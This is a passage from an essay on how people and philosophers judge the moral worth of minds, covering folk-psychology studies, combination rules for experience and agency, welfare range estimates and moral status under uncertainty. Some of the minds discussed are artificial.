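Most of the judgments so far about blobs, zombies and Vulcans come from a few philosophers, many of whom have a theory to defend. Psychologists have asked thousands of other people which beings matter and why. Their studies are good evidence about which features people care about, but much weaker evidence about whether those features interact, meaning that two together are worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

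### Seventeen accounts of consciousness

Between 2008 and 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch talked informally about consciousness with dozens of people, mostly academics he had met in graduate school. He asked whether they were conscious and how they could tell. If they answered with words like "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe the process they meant, part by part, in enough detail that someone could in principle check for it in another mind. Most of the conversations lasted between one and three hours. Critch took few notes and later wrote down about thirty people's answers from memory.

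Critch lists seventeen accounts, each given by no more than about three people. They include introspection, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, being awake, sensing where one's limbs are, and feeling located behind one's eyes. He remembers people calling what they described valuable in every case except the sense of being oriented in space. More than 80% of those who heard the other answers seemed surprised by them.

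Critch concludes that people use "consciousness" for whatever inner experience they each value, so they agree that consciousness is valuable while meaning different kinds of experience by it. In Kriegel's terms, they would agree only on the specific reading.

Readers of Critch's account objected that he had asked the wrong question. People can disagree about how a refrigerator works and still mean the same thing by "refrigerator", just as people with different theories of matter were all talking about matter before atoms were discovered. These readers argued that by ruling out "awareness" and "experience", Critch had excluded the words that best express what the accounts might have in common, and so had collected different theories of the same thing. They also objected that he had pressed people with several views to settle on one, because saying what matters most about something doesn't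 define it, just as "it gets you from one place to another" doesn't define "car".

Critch replied that consciousness is almost certainly a physical process, and that people coherently described different processes. But people can describe different parts of a process, or hold different theories about it, while using the word "consciousness" for the same thing. The interviews are also weak evidence about value. A person who describes sensing their limbs, and calls it valuable, may value it only as an example of experience. Critch did not ask people what the process would be worth without the other parts of their minds, so the interviews cannot show whether its value depends on them.

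### Two dimensions of mind

In the best-known experiment in this area, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a frog, a dog, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a robot and God. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on either one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one of six personal judgments, such as which character they would save from destruction.

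The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings, and found two such dimensions. Experience covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and Agency covered seven, including self-control, memory and planning. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

Experience and Agency were related to different moral judgments. Reluctance to harm a character correlated 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency, while judgments that a character deserved punishment correlated 0.22 with Experience and 0.82 with Agency. However, for the harm question, respondents were asked which character it would be more painful for them to harm, so their answers may reflect sympathy more than moral worth. The question about saving a character from destruction is closer to moral worth, and answers to it were related to both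 dimensions.

In people's judgments, consciousness was tied almost equally to Experience and Agency. Gray and colleagues described it to respondents as having experiences and being aware of things, and they report in their supporting material that it had a loading of 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency. (A loading measures how closely a capacity is tied to a dimension.) A respondent who says that a conscious being matters may therefore be crediting it with thought and self-control as well as feeling.

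Finding two dimensions does not show that people value experience and agency independently. The version of factor analysis that Gray and colleagues used makes the dimensions uncorrelated by design, and uncorrelated features can still interact. The number of dimensions is also in doubt. *Expanding the Mind Club* reports three studies, with 270 participants and 40 humans, animals and other things, in which a single dimension explained 82–84% of the variation. This differs less from the earlier result than it seems to, because experience alone explained 88% of the variation in Gray and colleagues' study and agency only 8%.

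The 2007 study was poorly suited to detecting an interaction. For each judgment, it averaged the responses for each of the 13 characters and correlated those averages with each dimension separately. The characters also differed in many other ways. God comes closest to a mind with goals and no experience, but people's attitudes to God are a poor guide to how they would judge a zombie.

A later theory, moral typecasting, does predict an interaction. It holds that people tend to see a being either as an agent, who does good or harm, or as a patient, who receives it. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral typecasting*, give the example of a child, whom people see as less of an agent than an adult and more of a patient. If the theory is right, the interaction would be negative, because agency could reduce people's concern for a being that suffers but could hardly reduce it for a being they weren't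 concerned about in the first place.

### Other cues

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue from a series of experiments that people rely on two independent cues, the capacity for pleasure and pain and the complexity of a being's thought and way of life (its agency). People considered it worse, for instance, to harm an alien species if it was intelligent. But two cues can each affect judgments and still interact, as they would if each counted on its own but counted for more when the other was present. Sytsma and Machery also found that agency matters particularly in abstract cases that arouse little empathy, which suggests that people give it more weight in some cases than in others.

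A third cue is character. Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, in *Cruel nature* (2014), argue from four studies that harmfulness, meaning a harmful rather than a benevolent disposition, affects moral standing at least as much as the other two cues. It is hard to treat harmfulness as a component of moral worth, because people may withhold protection from a dangerous animal in order to protect its victims. If it is a component, we might expect agency to count in favour of a kind creature and against a cruel one. Testing that would require comparing kind and cruel creatures at both high and low levels of agency.

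For *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, Jaeger and Bosten (2026) surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave a being was most strongly related to how capable they thought it was of feeling pleasure and pain. But that relation doesn't show whether people would value this capacity equally in a mind with goals and in one without them.

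Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026), in *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, asked 1,493 people about moral dilemmas, which beings have which capacities, and, directly, how consciousness and moral status are connected. People strongly associated consciousness with moral status but did not treat it as necessary or sufficient. This counts against both the both-required view and the view that goals count only in a conscious mind as descriptions of common opinion, since both views imply that a being without consciousness has no worth.

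It does not show whether people add the components, because someone who added scores and required a minimum total for moral status could give the same answers, as could someone who cared only about goals.

### Averages over many features

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once and asks people to choose between the resulting combinations. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used this method to compare 11 features of artificial beings. Each of the 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of descriptions and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of the features, set at random levels.

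The table shows how much some features raised a being's chance of being chosen. Most rows compare having the feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all, but the body row compares a human-like body with no body.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
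| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |

Each figure is an average over all the levels of the other features, so it can hide an interaction. In the earlier example of virtue and happiness, happiness adds 2 to the value of a virtuous person's situation and subtracts 2 from the value of a vicious person's. If both kinds of people are equally common, the average effect of happiness is zero, even though it changes the value in every case.

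The average effect also depends on which combinations the researchers include. On the both-required view, goals add 10 to a conscious mind and nothing to a mind that isn't conscious. The average effect of goals is therefore 5 if half the minds in the experiment are conscious, 9 if nine-tenths are, and 1 if one-tenth are.

This limitation applies to the average, but the design lets researchers check whether one feature's effect changes with the level of another, because the levels are random. Ladak and colleagues did this in a longer account of the experiment, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, and found no systematic evidence of interactions between any two features. For instance, autonomy did not clearly count for more in beings that act on moral judgments.

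Of these studies, this one best supports the idea that people add features up, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the test for interactions had less data than the averages did. Participants judged 30,238 descriptions, each with seven of the 11 features, so each feature appeared in about 19,200 descriptions, but any two appeared together in only about 11,500.

Second, the experiment did not include the combinations that matter most here. Ladak and colleagues deliberately described behaviour, such as expressing emotions, because some people think an artificial being could never feel anything. So no description stated whether a being had experience. Every being whose intelligence was described had at least some intelligence, since many of the other features seem to require it. If consciousness is an enabling condition, the interaction appears when we compare conscious minds with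 unconscious ones, but participants could not make that comparison from the descriptions.

Third, the effects are changes in the percentage of people who choose a being, and these may not be proportional to changes in worth. In a standard model of choice, a being with an advantage of 1 unit is chosen about 73% of the time, and one with an advantage of 2 units about 88% of the time. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the second adds 15. Features could therefore seem to interact in the percentages when people simply add their values, or seem to add up when they actually interact.

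### Changing one feature at a time

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, measured more directly what a feature is worth to people. In three experiments, 652 adults read about pairs of alien species and decided which group to save from a fire. One group always had ten members and a feature that the other group lacked. If a participant saved the ten, the researchers added one alien to the other group for the next participant. Otherwise, they removed one. Over enough participants, the size of the other group settles around the number that people value as much as the ten.

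In the second experiment, with 212 participants, the average sizes were as follows:

| Feature of the ten aliens | Equally valued number without it |
|---|---|
| Can tell apart very similar objects, such as two shades of red | 16.2 |
| Can learn to link a light with a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognise themselves in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Have the same DNA bases as humans | 12.2 |
| Have red blood | 10.9 |
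| Hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

In a third experiment, 390 people showed a similar pattern. They took mirror recognition as a stronger sign of consciousness than fine colour vision, but gave it less weight when choosing whom to save. This is surprising if moral worth rests on self-awareness, as Kant and many later philosophers have thought.

The experiments could not detect an interaction, because they tested each feature against only one background. In effect, they put contrast arguments to hundreds of people. The aliens without fine colour vision could still see, learn and look for food, so the results show how much people value fine colour vision in a mind that already has these abilities. This is compatible with Shepherd's judgment that lab-grown tissue with vivid vision has no more interests than a plant, since the tissue can do nothing else.

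### Crossing sentience with autonomy

An experiment with the four minds needs four groups of participants. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports one. Across the paper's four experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant. The first experiment varied whether Corion chose its own goals and acted on its own initiative, and the second varied whether it could sense and feel. The table gives the effects on two measures of moral consideration, in standard deviations.

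| Description | Participants | Acceptable treatment of AI | Fairness applies to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous rather than not | 254 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Sentient rather than not | 256 | 0.24 (not statistically significant) | 0.26 |

Autonomy had the larger effects here, but across all of Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy had the larger effect on people's sense of threat.

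The first two experiments also show that it is hard to change people's view of one component without changing their view of another. Describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100, although the description did not mention feelings. Describing it as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. Some of the apparent effect of autonomy on moral consideration may therefore come from people inferring that Corion has feelings.

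The third experiment dealt with this by specifying whether Corion had each feature. Its 741 participants read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient (185 people), only autonomous (200), only sentient (183), or both (173). This design can detect an interaction between autonomy and sentience because it covers all four combinations.

Pauketat and colleagues predicted that people would give the most consideration after reading about an assistant with both features and the least after reading about one with neither. This prediction can't distinguish addition from interaction, because it follows both if the features simply add and if each counts for more when the other is present. Detecting an interaction also takes many more people than detecting a single effect. With groups of this size, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.4 standard deviations,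 which is nearly as large as the biggest effect in the table.

The questions about moral consideration were also about robots and AI in general, such as whether they deserve respect. The answers therefore measure how much reading about Corion changed participants' attitudes to all such systems, and only indirectly how much they thought Corion mattered. Participants may also have doubted the descriptions. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other things, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

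Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, gave children and adults in the United States and Spain dilemmas that crossed species (human or monkey) with cognitive capacity. Participants tended to favour individuals with higher capacities whatever their species, though children did so less reliably. This is evidence that people treat cognitive capacity as separable from species, but it doesn't show whether the same increase in capacity counts for as much in a monkey as in a human.

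### From what people judge to what matters

Even a large experiment with all four minds could mislead us if it compared only group averages. Suppose half the participants think a mind needs both experience and goals to have any worth, and the other half think either one is enough for full worth.

| | Neither | Experience only | Goals only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
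| Second half | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Average | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The averages are perfectly additive, even though nobody in the experiment adds the components. To avoid being misled by the averages, researchers could ask each person about all four minds.

Studies would also need to separate worth from welfare. When people say it is worse to harm a being that expresses emotions, they may think that the being matters more, or only that the same treatment would hurt it more. Questions about whom to save, such as a choice between a human and a rabbit, have the same problem.

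Even if researchers solved these problems and found that nearly everyone adds the value of experience and the value of goals, this would not show that moral worth is additive, since most people can be wrong about what matters. But philosophers often rely on intuitions about cases, and experiments can show whether other people share them. If hardly anyone agreed with Chalmers that it is monstrous to kill a Vulcan, he would at least need to explain the disagreement.

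Experiments can also show that irrelevant factors influence our judgments. People give some weight to an alien's DNA, and they give more weight to an artificial being's human-like body than to its autonomy. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) review evidence that mere species membership similarly shapes our intuitions about humans, and consider whether this undermines common intuitions about the moral status of animals.

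However, we can dismiss such an influence only if we have already decided that it is irrelevant. In the conjoint data, a human-like body and emotional expression both make people more reluctant to harm a being. We discount the body because its shape doesn't by itself affect how the being's life goes, and we take emotional expression seriously because it may be a sign of suffering, but we can't get either reason from the percentages.

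Sytsma and Machery think one philosophical tradition bases moral standing on pleasure and pain, and another on complex thought, because ordinary people respond to both cues. If so, the long history of both traditions is weaker evidence that both features matter, since philosophers may have inherited these responses from ordinary psychology instead of discovering independently that each feature has value.

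## How can minds that differ in several components be compared?

To compare two minds that have the same components in different proportions, we need a rule for combining the components, and different rules can give opposite rankings. Suppose mind A scores 9 on experience and 1 on agency, while mind B scores 4 on each. Adding the scores ranks A higher, 10 to 8, but multiplying them ranks B higher, 16 to 9.

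| Rule | A (9 and 1) | B (4 and 4) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | A |
| Maximum | 9 | 4 | A |
| Product | 9 | 16 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | B |

People may therefore agree on every fact about A and B and still disagree about how they compare. Even people who use the sum may disagree, because they also have to choose weights. If experience has a weight of *w* and agency a weight of 1 − *w*, A has the higher sum only if *w* is more than 0.375.

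The rules also depend on different features of the measuring scale. If we double everyone's agency scores, A has 9 and 2 and B has 4 and 8, so B now has the higher sum, 12 to 11. B still has the higher product, as it would in any units. But the product depends on where zero is. If we add 10 to every original score, A has the higher product, 209 to 196, while the ranking by sum stays as it was originally. So we shouldn't multiply scores from a test whose zero point is arbitrary.

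A mind that scored 9 on experience and 4 on agency would rank at least as high as both A and B under all four rules. We need to choose a rule only when each mind scores higher than the other on at least one component.

### Sorting minds into levels

In *Moral Status* (1997), the philosopher Mary Anne Warren rejects the search for a single criterion and proposes seven principles. Life gives a being some protection, sentience gives it protection against cruelty, and moral agency gives it full and equal basic rights. Other principles concern relationships. For example, sentient humans who are not moral agents have the same rights as those who are, and an animal can gain status from its role in an ecosystem or a human community.

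For features of the mind, Warren's rule resembles the maximum. A sentient moral agent has the full rights that come with agency, and sentience doesn't add to them. But relationships also matter, so two animals with identical minds can differ in status. Her principles cover how to treat beings, which comparing their minds alone can't settle.

Brouwer and van der Deijl explain that, on Kagan's view, the capacities needed for welfare and those needed for agency can both raise a being's moral worth. This leads to what Kagan calls the problem of normal variation. Ordinary adults differ in their capacities, so it seems some must matter slightly more than others.

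Kagan answers that we should judge moral rules by how well people could follow them. If there were dozens of levels of status, we would often put beings in the wrong one, so he expects the best rules to have no more than about six. All normal adults would share one level. Below them might come a level for dolphins and great apes, then one for dogs and pigs, and so on down to insects. He offers these groups only as an illustration, and he allows for exceptions, such as a golden retriever that can write poetry after taking a miraculous vitamin.

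Dividing moral status into levels makes the components interact even if nothing else does. Suppose we add a mind's scores for feeling and agency, and its status rises a level when the total reaches 5, 10 and 15. Two more points of agency will move a mind with a total of 4 up a level but leave a mind with a total of 6 at the same level, even if the two minds started with the same agency and differed only in feeling. Someone who believes that worth is additive could still accept Kagan's levels, on the grounds that they reflect our limitations rather than the minds' worth.

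### Multiplying welfare by status

In *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* (2020), Jason Schukraft of the research organisation Rethink Priorities looks for a common currency that people with different views could use. He proposes

status-adjusted welfare = welfare × moral status

where moral status is the degree to which a being's welfare matters, from 0 to 1. If a person has a status of 1 and a mouse has a status of 0.2, a benefit of 10 counts as 10 for the person and 2 for the mouse. Unitarians can use the formula too, by giving every being that matters a status of 1.

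When capacity for welfare is multiplied by moral status, the same component can count twice. Philosophers list self-awareness and long-term planning, for instance, both among the capacities that make a better life possible and among those that raise moral status. Suppose an animal's life can go only a tenth as well as a human's, and we set its status at a tenth of a human's for that reason. Its best possible life then counts for a hundredth of the best human life. Schukraft sees no clear reason why a life should gain extra value merely because it was already more valuable. He prefers to let individual capacities determine status, rather than the capacity for welfare itself. But planning could still raise both factors, so anyone who uses the formula needs a separate reason for including it in each.

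Kagan's main argument for including status concerns fairness. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 and a human's can reach 100, and the mouse is now at 9 and the human at 10. If we should give priority to whoever is worse off, we should help the mouse, although it is doing almost as well as a mouse can. Kagan avoids this conclusion by adjusting their welfare levels for status. Tatjana Višak instead traces this problem to theories on which welfare differs so much between species. She argues that welfare subjects of different species have the same capacity for welfare, even if their cognitive abilities differ (Višak 2022). If she is right, greater intelligence doesn't increase the first factor in Schukraft's formula, though it might still increase the second.

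### Whole animals or separate features

We could try to avoid choosing a rule by asking people to compare whole animals. In one survey of 50 people, the typical respondent thought that a human was worth 500 chickens or 50 cows. An attempt to replicate it with 263 people found 25 chickens or 3 cows. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, also by Schukraft, describes a third survey, of 490 people. Some valued animals as much as humans, and others valued them quadrillions of times less. One reasonable way of analysing the answers supported the first survey, and another supported the second.

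Individual judgments of this kind are also easy to misread. Kagan would not give up a single day as a person for an extra lifetime as a fly. Since a human life lasts about 28,000 days, he infers that a fly's life contains less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a human life. Schukraft points out that this comparison is unfair, because a fruit fly lives only about 30 days. We can infer only that a day as a fly contains less than a thirtieth of the welfare in a day as a person.

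Schukraft favours scoring features one at a time. Researchers would list the features that might matter, find measurable signs of each, give them weights, and score perhaps 30 features in 30 orders of animals. He estimates this would take 5,000 to 7,000 hours of work. If the researchers then added up the weighted scores, they would assume that worth is additive.

Schukraft doubts that assumption. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who describes "combination effects", in which a property raises a being's moral status only if the being also has certain other properties. Honey bees and cows both care for their young, but this might raise the status of cows more if cows have a greater capacity for choice. Schukraft thinks accounting for such effects would be extremely hard.

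Even without them, he expects to find only a range for each weight. If we knew only that the weight of experience lay between 0.3 and 0.6, B would have the higher sum at one end of the range and A at the other.

### Estimates of welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) addresses the narrower question of how individuals' welfare ranges compare. An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a given time. The estimates assume hedonism and the unitarian view, so they include no separate factor for moral status.

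Nobody can measure directly how intense an animal's pleasures and pains are. The researchers started from theories of what such feelings do, for example that they help animals learn or compare options. From these theories, they drew up a list of more than 100 indicators of how complex an animal's mental representations, decisions and emotions are. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of these indicators in 11 farmed species, combined the results in several models, and adjusted them for the probability that each species is sentient and for possible differences in how fast it experiences time. Here are some of the results, on a scale where the human range is 1:

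| Animal | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure for chickens concerns the intensity of feelings at a time, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Comparing whole lives also requires multiplying by lifespan. If an animal has a range of 0.5 and lives for 10 years, its lifetime capacity for welfare is a sixteenth of that of a human who lives for 80.

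We value an improvement by multiplying the welfare range by the share of it that the improvement covers. Suppose chickens have a tenth of the human range, both ranges are symmetrical around zero, and moving hens out of cages takes them from half as badly off as they could be to a quarter as badly off. Each hen then gains the equivalent of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of a year of healthy human life per year.

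In these estimates, intelligence counts only as evidence about feeling. An intelligent animal that felt nothing would have a welfare range of zero, however many of the other indicators it had, because sentience is a precondition for welfare.

Critics have questioned the indicators. The researchers usually recorded each one as present or absent, although many come in degrees. Parental care is much more elaborate in humans than in chickens, but Rethink Priorities could not find a way to score the difference without bias in favour of humans. The evidence also has many gaps. According to *The Welfare Range Table*, which reports the literature search, many of the traits that scientists know least about are affective ones, which a hedonist would most like to know about. The researchers find it implausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, but they let the result stand because the likely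 ranges overlap so much and they had no principled way to correct it.

Rethink Priorities replies to critics of hedonism that rejecting it should reduce the estimates for animals by about two-thirds at most, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on almost any theory of welfare. For example, suppose pleasure and pain make up a third of the human range, and an animal has 0.3 of the human range for pleasure and pain but none of the other goods, such as friendship or knowledge. Its total range is then 0.1. This calculation assumes that pleasure is worth as much without the other goods as with them. If it were worth less without them, the reduction could be larger.

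### Richness that depends on feeling

Welfare ranges measure how intense feelings can be. In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Shepherd proposes instead that a being's moral status depends on how rich its experience is, provided it has feelings. Once an experience involves some feeling, everything else in it can add to its value. He compares the capacity for feeling to a painter's skill, and the rest of the mind to colours, brushes and canvases.

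Richness has three aspects, which Shepherd says interact. Size is how many kinds of conscious property a being can experience. Complexity is how many of them it can combine in a single experience. Coherence is how well its experiences make sense together over time.

Counting combinations illustrates how size and complexity could interact. A being that can experience 10 kinds of property, two at a time, has 45 pairs. If it could combine five at a time, it would have 252 groups. For a being with 20 kinds, the same change would raise the number from 190 to 15,504. The number of combinations is not a measure of value, and Shepherd gives no formula. But if value rose even roughly with this number, greater complexity would be worth far more to the being with the larger range of experience.

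Shepherd applies his view to Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that spiders may perceive the world in sophisticated ways but have little or no feeling that motivates them, while the reverse may be true of gastropods, such as snails. Suppose a spider scores 9 for perception and 0 for feeling, and a snail scores 2 and 3. The spider ranks higher if the scores are added (9 to 5), but the snail ranks higher if they are multiplied (6 to 0). The snail also ranks higher on Shepherd's view, because a spider without feelings would have no experiences of value for its perception to enrich.

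### Two ways of counting dimensions

*When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding what we owe to AI systems that might be conscious. It has five dimensions: phenomenal consciousness, valence, awareness of one's own mental states, a sense of oneself as continuing over time, and agency. Valence requires consciousness, but otherwise a system can have any of these without the others. Each dimension has three thresholds for how strong the evidence is that a system has it.

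Mikeda offers two ways of turning the results into a stage from 0 to 4, with stronger protections at higher stages. The nested approach allows a system to reach a higher stage only if it has met the conditions for the lower ones, starting with consciousness. The counting approach uses only the number of dimensions at each threshold. For example, a system might reach the first threshold for consciousness and continuity, the second for agency, and none for valence or self-awareness. The counting approach puts this system at stage 2 because one dimension has reached the second threshold, while the nested approach puts it at stage 1 because stage 2 requires self-awareness.

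If new evidence shows that the system reaches the first threshold for self-awareness, under nesting it rises two stages to stage 3, while under counting it stays at stage 2.

Mikeda acknowledges that counting treats the dimensions as independent when they may not be. Valence is the clearest case, because any system with valence is also conscious and so has two of the five dimensions, whereas a system with agency might have only one. Nesting avoids this problem, but it allows a system to reach stage 3 without valence. It therefore gives a Vulcan considerable protection, which Chalmers would want but a defender of affective sentientism would oppose.

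Both approaches rank systems by the strength of the evidence, not by how much of each feature they have. We might have overwhelming evidence that one system feels faint discomfort and only moderate evidence that another is in agony. The first system could meet a higher evidential threshold without having more at stake.

### Different features, different duties

It may be better to compare minds separately for each kind of treatment than to look for a single ranking. James Rachels, whom Schukraft quotes, thought that each feature of a being is relevant to some ways of treating it and not to others. For example, a being's ability to feel pain gives us a duty not to torture it, and its autonomy gives us a duty not to coerce it. Rachels concluded that a being has moral standing only with respect to particular kinds of treatment, not in general. Mikeda similarly links valence to a duty to minimise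 unpleasant states, and a sense of continuity to a duty not to erase memories without good reason.

On this view, A might have the stronger claim not to suffer and B the stronger claim not to be controlled, and we would not have to add up their scores. But we may still have to choose between them, for instance if we can spare A pain only by locking B up. Kagan grants that a single scale may turn out to be an oversimplification, but thinks it is good enough for now.

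One duty might apply to a being that has no welfare at all. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She judges reliably what is worth doing, understands her situation, acts on her judgments, and has not had her values implanted by anyone else. She is therefore autonomous, but she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Mogensen argues that we could wrong her even though we could not benefit or harm her:

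1. Nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no capacity for emotions or other pleasant or unpleasant states.
2. A being can be autonomous without that capacity.
3. Some of our duties to respect a being's autonomy do not depend on its welfare.

Mogensen supports the first premise with Railton's resonance constraint. He describes Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes that small-town life would be best for him but becomes glum whenever he visits a small town. Mogensen thinks Stan is mistaken. People who believe that knowledge is good for us however we feel about it will reject the premise. Mogensen answers that knowledge may require full belief, and that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence. Even if this reply is narrow, his argument needs only one possible autonomous being without welfare.

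He supports the third premise with the example of someone who secretly adds meat to a vegan housemate's lentil stew to give her more protein. This is wrong even if she avoids meat for the sake of animals rather than for her own good. Respecting her autonomy therefore involves more than respecting her view of what is good for her.

Mogensen also thinks it would be wrong to kill beings like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy berry. Chalmers makes a similar judgment about Vulcans and explains it by their consciousness. Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone explains it, since a sea creature that heard only a low, muffled tone would hardly matter. Chalmers could reply that Vulcans matter more than the sea creature because they have conscious thoughts. Mogensen leaves open whether an autonomous being must be conscious.

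If Mogensen is right, Schukraft's formula omits part of what matters. Artemis's welfare is zero, so her status-adjusted welfare is zero even if her status is 1. Her welfare range is also zero. Neither figure can represent a duty not to interfere with her. Giving her some welfare for the sake of the calculation would not solve the problem, because duties to help differ from duties of respect. Mogensen points out that someone who needs money for food has a claim on us that someone who wants money for their church does not, even if the second person cares more about the church than about eating.

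His account of killing also implies that autonomy and welfare interact. He thinks that killing a person is about equally wrong whether they are young or old, happy or depressed, except perhaps in extreme cases, because the wrong consists mainly in failing to respect their autonomy. For an animal without autonomy, the wrong presumably depends on the welfare it loses. The amount of future welfare lost would then affect the wrongness of killing a mouse much more than the wrongness of killing a person. So even if autonomy and welfare ground different duties, their contributions to the wrongness of a single act need not be additive.

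### When we are unsure which components a mind has

We often don't know whether an animal or a machine has a given component. Estimating the probability of each component separately may not be enough to work out a mind's expected worth, which is the average of its possible worths, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a mind has a 50% chance of having experience and a 50% chance of having goals. The table shows its expected worth in three cases: each component is worth 5 alone and the values add up, only the pair has value and is worth 10, or either component is enough for a worth of 10.

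| How the components go together | Chance of having both | Each adds 5 | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Always together | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The expected worth is always 5 if the components are additive. Otherwise it also depends on the chance that the mind has both. In general, if a mind with neither component is worth 0,

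expected worth = *pa* + *qb* + *ri*

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of experience and goals, *a* and *b* are what each is worth alone, *r* is the probability of having both, and *i* is the interaction. When *i* is zero, the last term disappears and the separate probabilities *p* and *q* are enough.

Separate estimates for each component still limit the probability that a mind has both. If experience and goals each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of both must be between 0.8 and 0.9. On the both-required view, if a mind with both is worth 10, its expected worth is then between 8 and 9. The range is widest when each component is about as likely to be present as absent, as is often the case with unfamiliar minds.

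There are reasons to expect the components to be correlated. Mogensen suggests that an autonomous being may need a central system that makes information available throughout its mind. According to global workspace theories, such a system also makes a being conscious. If these theories are right, autonomy and experience may always occur together. If experience instead depends on something that only living bodies have, a machine could be autonomous without having experiences. Because we are uncertain which theory of consciousness is correct, we are also uncertain how the components are correlated.

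For an enabling condition, we need only one conditional estimate. If welfare requires sentience, an animal's expected welfare range is the probability that it is sentient multiplied by the welfare range we would expect if it is. Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges on the assumption that the animal is sentient. Multiplying by an average over all the possibilities instead would count the chance that the animal feels nothing twice.

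The calculation changes if agency can also give a being moral status. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives bees an average probability of sentience of 0.466 and treats this as the probability that they matter morally. Suppose agency were also enough for bees to matter, and they had a 50% chance of having it. The probability that they matter would be 0.5 if every sentient bee were also an agent, about 0.73 if sentience and agency were independent, and 0.966 if the two never occurred together.

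We may also be unsure which rule is correct, and averaging the rules' results does not solve this. Suppose we think the sum and the product are equally likely to be right. A has a sum of 10 and a product of 9, which average 9.5. B has a sum of 8 and a product of 16, which average 12, so B ranks higher. But if we replace the product with its square root, which ranks minds in the same order, the averages become 6.5 for A and 6 for B, and A ranks higher. Before we can average the rules, we have to decide how much worth under one rule corresponds to a given amount under the other, and we can't work that out from the minds' scores.
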